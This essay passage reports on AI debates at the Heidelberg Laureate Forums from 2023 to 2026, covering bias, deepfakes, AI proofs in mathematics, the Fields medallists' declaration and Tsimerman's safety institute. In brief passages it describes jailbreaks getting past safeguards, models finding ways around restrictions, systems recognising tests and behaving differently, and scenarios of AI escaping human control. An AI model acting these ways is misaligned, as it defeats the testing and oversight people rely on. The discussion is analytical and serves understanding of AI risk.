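Mihai's summary does not list those factors. Reasonable candidates would be how bad the harm could get, how many people could cause it, and whether anyone could stop it afterwards. An open model is riskier on the last factor than the same model behind a company's website, and a simple yes or no to "generative AI" would miss that difference. Seven months earlier, Cerf had urged similar caution about investment, warning against putting money into chatbots just because they were "cool" (Prakash, 2023, *'Father of the internet'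 Vint Cerf tells investors to think*).

Cerf also pointed out that users can sometimes "jailbreak" a model, meaning they use prompts to get around its restrictions. Safeguards have since improved, but sophisticated attackers can still get past them about half the time within ten attempts, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

Researchers foresaw some misuse of Stable Diffusion, so lack of imagination does not explain all misuse. Rombach and colleagues warned in their 2021 paper that cheaper image generation would make misinformation and deepfakes (deliberately manipulated pictures) easier to produce, and that deepfakes harm women disproportionately. They published anyway because they also expected wider access to do good. At the 2025 forum, the audience voted "deepfakes and misinformation" the most important AI challenge of the next ten years, according to the Heidelberg Laureate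 Forum's *Shaping AI for the People*.

Bruce argued that developers should try to prevent problems even though they can't predict them all. She was particularly concerned about bias. Society is already unequal in many ways, and technology can "perpetuate" this, so she wanted developers to design for equity and justice from the start.

Stable Diffusion supports her diagnosis. Its developers wrote in the version 1 model card, quoted in a Hugging Face thread titled *Request*, that it "mirrors and exacerbates biases" so strongly that viewers should be cautious whatever the prompt. Rombach and colleagues had left the extent of such distortion as an open research question. Bruce's approach would have meant measuring the distortion before release and deciding how much was acceptable. A warning label is honest, but it leaves users to deal with the bias, and people misrepresented by a biased picture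 may never see the label. Mihai doesn't quote enough of Bruce to show how she would have set the acceptable level, or who should decide when fairness conflicts with another goal.

The organisers had also planned to ask whether universities teach ethics effectively. Cerf doubted that anyone can teach it, though he thought people can learn and practise it, and wanted "more immersion in an environment where ethics are more visible". This is a plausible criticism of a single compulsory course, but immersion depends on the workplace, and people at a company racing to release a product may learn to neglect ethics. A year later, Cerf made the more practical suggestion that economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and other experts should advise computer professionals on technology's effects on society (GNA, *Vinton Cerf*, 2024).

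Cerf also compared AI to a hammer that "can pound nails and it can pound heads", depending on what its user wants. The comparison fits deepfakes, where someone intends the harm, but it fits the panels' other worries badly. A lawyer can receive an invented court case without asking for one, and a request for a picture of a doctor can produce a stereotype that few users want.

### Loss of control and extinction

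The hammer comparison also leaves out the possibility that an AI system might act against the wishes of everyone using it, a prominent worry in 2023. The organisers came close to raising this in the second panel's abstract, where they mentioned the "deep concerns" of some Turing Award recipients and algorithms that people "cannot fully predict". However, none of the three topics they planned for the conversation dealt with loss of control.

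Mihai reports no discussion of human extinction or loss of control on either panel. The closest passage is a remark, in Mihai's own words and without an example, that complex models can sometimes find "unexpected ways around restrictions". TIB's catalogue entries for the two recordings only repeat the organisers' abstracts, so only the recordings can show whether anyone raised the subject. Hellman had given his talk on existential threats at the forum the day before.

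## What did laureates say about AI from 2024 to 2026?

At the 2024 forum, the main AI panel discussed what small children could still learn better than machines. A year later, three laureates predicted that AI would surpass human knowledge, starting with mathematics. By the time the 2026 forum opened, AI had resolved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and 25 Fields medallists had protested against how AI companies were treating their field. Another Fields medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, had given up mathematical research to work on AI safety.

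### 2024: smarter than a grandmaster, more ignorant than a toddler

The 2024 Hot Topic panel compared learning in people and machines. According to the organisers' abstract in TIB's *The Paradox of Artificial Intelligence*, the "paradox" in the title is that tasks people find hard seem to be easy for machines, and the reverse. AI had beaten the best players at chess and Go, but toddlers were better at common sense, reasoning about cause and effect, and learning from a few examples. Roboticists know an older version of this as Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec argued that it arose because perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had been evolving for very little time.

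The organisers also asked how people could benefit from intelligent machines "without losing our own skills", and whether schools should teach mathematics and computer science differently. Bennie Mols, a Dutch science journalist, put these questions to the psychologists Celeste Kidd and Brigitte Röder, the mathematician Po-Shen Loh, and Eric Schulz, who directs an institute for human-centred AI in Munich. None of the four is a laureate, although Mols said about 25 laureates were at the forum.

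Vint Cerf did speak about AI that week, at a press conference that Griffin (2024) reported in *Insights from Computing Laureates of the 11th Heidelberg Laureate Forum*. Cerf was impressed by AI systems but thought they had weaknesses, and said that people who use powerful woodworking tools need to know how the tools work if they want to keep their fingers. This is a better comparison than the one he made to a hammer in 2023, because a saw can injure someone who meant no harm. However, nobody understands a large neural network as well as a carpenter can understand a saw by taking it apart.

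### 2025: AI beyond human knowledge

On 15 September 2025, Sanjeev Arora, David Silver and Richard Sutton each gave a Spark Talk. According to Skuse in *Mathematicians' New Best Friend?*, their shared message was that AI will "transcend human knowledge and capabilities" and that it will affect mathematics first. The claim about mathematics seems to have come mainly from Arora, whose talk was titled "Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?"

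Arora's case rests on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In the standard version, as Harris (2025) explains in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, people mark the model's answers. That is slow and expensive. In mathematics a program can do the marking, if the model writes its proofs in a formal language such as Lean. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. (Harris describes Lean as Arora's own project, but the Princeton system he works on is Goedel-Prover, a model that writes formal proofs.)

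If a model can prove a certain kind of theorem in 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify without human help. Training on that proof makes the model a little better, so it succeeds more often in the next round and can start on harder theorems. Arora also pointed out that the machine is "basically tireless".

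A checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem was worth proving, so a system that sets its own questions might produce endless true but trivial theorems. Arora expected AI to be good at conjectures too, which he called "the creative part". His reason was that "whatever we thought was hard for AI is often easy, and vice versa". That is a fair summary of the previous ten years, but it is a weak reason to expect good conjectures in particular, and Arora himself called it a guess.

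In BTA's *AI Must Learn From Experience, Say Researchers at Heidelberg Laureate Forum* (2025), Silver, who leads the reinforcement-learning team at Google DeepMind, compares human knowledge to fossil fuel and learning from experience to renewable energy. The supply of human writing is limited, and a model that only imitates it has no obvious way to discover what nobody has written down. A system that acts and observes the results produces new data, which improve as the system does. Silver's team had already done this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from games against itself and then beat the earlier version that had defeated a world champion.

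Silver's idea should work best where feedback is quick, clear and harmless, which is one good reason to expect it to succeed in mathematics first. A game of Go has a clear winner, and a formal proof is either valid or not. But a medical treatment may take years to show whether it worked, and a system that experiments on patients can harm them while it learns.

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thought people would understand the principles of intelligence within a few decades. He told researchers to stay focused on that goal and not let applications, large language models or questions of safety distract them. BTA reports no explicit position from him on calls to restrict AI, though he said that cooperation should be decentralised and that institutions may help in the short term but tend to become dictatorial. He described AI as the inevitable next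 step in the evolution of human intelligence. Someone with these views would probably oppose central controls on AI.

BTA's account of Sutton's views may be imprecise, because the news agency was summarising a short talk and it credits Manjul Bhargava with a talk on quality control that the forum's programme lists under Madhu Sudan. If the account is right, Sutton's argument overlooks that distrust of powerful institutions is also a reason to care about AI safety, because a government or company that controlled a very capable system could become dictatorial much more easily.

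### Doubts about the forecasts

Skuse found many of the young mathematicians uneasy after these talks about whether they would have jobs in five or ten years, and whether people would still do the creative part of mathematics. The next day Arora discussed these questions with Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences and Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa.

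Gómez-Serrano, who was working on the coding agent AlphaEvolve with Google DeepMind and the Fields medallist Terence Tao, said that mathematicians used to measure progress in years or decades and "now we can start to measure things in months". When asked whether institutions would spend less on training researchers, he said AI might or might not affect hiring, but Fraser was sure it would affect jobs.

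Yang-Hui He was enthusiastic about AI in mathematics but thought the technology had a long way to go. He and his colleagues had proposed a "Birch test" for conjectures made by AI. The AI must produce the conjecture without human influence, people must be able to interpret it, and it must be interesting enough that they want to work on it. Nothing in hundreds of papers had passed. A 2021 DeepMind paper on knots came close but failed the last part because the researchers could prove what the AI had suggested. His own group's "murmurations", patterns in elliptic curves that look like flocks of starlings, failed the first part because people had chosen the algorithm.

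The last part of the test is odd, because if a conjecture fails once somebody proves it, an AI that could prove all its own conjectures would never pass, however brilliant the conjectures were. This makes the test a poor measure of what AI can do, though it may be useful for judging whether AI leaves interesting work for people.

Fraser doubted that any of this was inevitable. AI would take people out of the loop only if they chose to step out, Fraser said, and "we have a lot of agency" over what to invent and how to use it. Mathematicians do have that agency over their own work, but they have less over the field as a whole, because an AI company doesn't need their permission to work on an open problem.

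Arora and Yang-Hui He were more relaxed about a future without people in the loop. Arora pointed out that chess is more popular than ever, although machines have been better at it for 25 years. Yang-Hui He said mathematicians would become "priests to oracles", explaining proofs that machines had found, much as professors of English write commentary on Shakespeare.

A second panel, on the physical sciences, brought together Silver, Fraser and the physicists Thea Klæboe Årrestad and Kyle Cranmer. In the abstract for both panels, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum raised the concern that machine learning might give technology companies undue influence over pure research and draw science away from explanations simple enough for people to understand.

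Later that week, a panel on research integrity focused particularly on how AI tools have contributed to fraud in academic publishing, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *12th HLF*. One of the panellists, Eunsang Lee, looks for fraud in manuscripts submitted to the publisher Springer Nature. Arora's hopes for mathematics depend on quick, reliable checking, which most other fields lack. A language model can write a plausible fake paper in minutes, but a reviewer may need hours to discover that the data never existed.

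### What AI had solved a year later

Arora's forecast for mathematics held up well. On 8 September 2026, five days before the next forum, OpenAI announced that it had resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem (Tsingos, 2026, *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI*). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Gómez-Serrano had used neural networks to study the same question for Euler's older equation, which leaves out friction.

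A month later, OpenAI released 722 papers written by its models, covering almost every branch of mathematics. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin lamented that the papers had solved every problem he was working on. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also produced with AI. At the 2025 forum, Yang-Hui He had said that an automatically generated proof of the hypothesis was in the "distant future".

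Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that by October 2026, language models could produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. This is much faster than the "months" Gómez-Serrano mentioned.

These results are weaker evidence for the mechanisms the laureates described. The breakthroughs came from language models, which Sutton had called a distraction and Silver had contrasted with systems that learn from experience. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, so Silver and Sutton can claim some credit. Success in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, doesn't show that AI will surpass human knowledge as quickly in fields where checking is slow or disputed.

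### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but objected to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark.

The signatories argued that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had a new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until it was fit for a textbook and sometimes for practical use. In their view, solving problems is therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and if a company mass-produces answers, mathematicians may get the proof without the insight. The signatories also complained that companies announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up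 or enough credit to earlier work.

Tao signed even though he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The week he signed, he wrote that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

The declaration also exposes a weakness in Arora's comparison with chess. People can always start a new game of chess, however well programs play, but once a program proves a conjecture, a doctoral student who has spent two years on it has to find another.

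Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but rejected the declaration's main premise. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have always varied. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he didn't want to tell the second group, which includes him, that their temperament was wrong. (Gowers has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, but says the company has never paid him.)

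Gowers also recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier, and learned a lot about sequences from the attempt. He tells the story to support the medallists' point that people learn from problems they fail to solve. It also suggests that students can learn from a problem long after someone else has solved it, as long as they don't look up the answer. This makes the threat to learning look smaller than the threat to careers, since mathematicians don't get jobs for proving known results. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that departments give more weight to talks, discussion and mentoring when hiring, and less to papers alone.

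The complaints about rushed announcements and missing credit are the strongest part of the declaration. They don't depend on any view of what mathematics is for, and companies could address them by taking more time before they publish.

The 2026 forum opened two days after the declaration appeared. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum had announced lectures by two of the signatories, Yu Deng and Efim Zelmanov, and a panel called "AI in Mathematical Research" on what the models' growing powers of reasoning might make possible and what concerns they raise. Tony Feng, who works at both Berkeley and Google DeepMind, was to lead it. The other panellists were:

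- Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University and a longstanding critic of attempts to mechanise mathematics
- Ursula Martin, an emeritus professor at Oxford who has studied how mathematicians work together
- Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, who had worked with DeepMind on the 2021 paper that came close to passing the Birch test
- Tsimerman, who had not signed the declaration

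The line-up included at least one sceptic and several people who had worked closely with AI companies, which suggests that the organisers wanted real disagreement. The announcement can't show who took which side, but the proceedings are on the forum's YouTube channel, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The 13th HLF 2026* (2026).

### Tsimerman on safe superintelligence

Tsimerman used the word "safety" to describe his worry about AI systems that act in ways nobody wants, not even the companies that build them. The 25 medallists were troubled by a different problem, a conflict between companies and mathematicians, which they called "misalignment".

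In the abstract of his Spark Talk, *AI Safety and Mathematics*, Tsimerman describes security and policy as hard problems. Even if people get both right, he writes, it is "extremely complicated" to design and direct a superintelligent system so that it acts in ways we would call safe or good, or even just avoids catastrophe.

The promised reasons aren't in the abstract, but Tsimerman gave some in an interview published three days before the forum, Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. He said developers don't write a neural network's behaviour line by line. Training produces a "pile of numbers", and nobody knows how to extract from it what the system has learned or how it makes decisions. He thinks the right ideas for a safe superintelligence don't exist yet, and that mathematicians are used to working on such problems.

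Some simple statistics show why testing alone can't close the gap. If a system passes n random tests without a single failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is roughly:

failure rate ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the system could still fail in 0.03% of cases, or 300,000 times in a billion uses. Even that estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a very capable system might recognise a test and behave differently.

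In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), an essay published in TIME ten weeks after the forum, Tsimerman calls mathematics critical to understanding the foundations of a technology in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". A proof can cover every case at once. For example, it can show that the sum of any two odd numbers is even without anyone testing every pair.

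A proof applies only to what its definitions cover. Arora's method works because a valid proof has an exact definition, which a program can check. A safe or good action has no such definition, and a theorem based on a poor one could give false confidence. Mathematicians might therefore help most at first with narrower questions, such as how to tell what a network has learned, where a correct answer is easier to define.

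After receiving the Fields Medal in July 2026, Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI, and in August OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Mathematics* (2026) listed him as a member of the company's research staff. According to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*, the move drew harsh criticism. In early September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), where he is co-founder and scientific director. Be Giant describes it as independent of any company. The institute will be in the San Francisco Bay Area, plans its first full research semester for January 2027, and will skip peer review when it would delay the spread of useful ideas.

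His link to OpenAI is a reason to scrutinize what he says about the company, but it doesn't explain his fears about AI, which he had already set out in a 2025 paper with Andrew Critch. The paper classifies ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all of humanity. In some scenarios, people misuse AI, and in others, AI escapes human control.

Gowers, who advises MAISI, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more than mathematics, especially in the short term. The case for the institute is that the stakes justify even a small contribution. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

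That figure requires cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians removed only a thousandth of a 10% risk, they would save about 800,000 lives on average. That would still easily justify a small institute, but Gowers offers 0.1% only as an illustration, and nobody knows whether the true effect would be close to that. Their work could even increase the risk if a better theory of neural networks helped companies build more powerful systems sooner.
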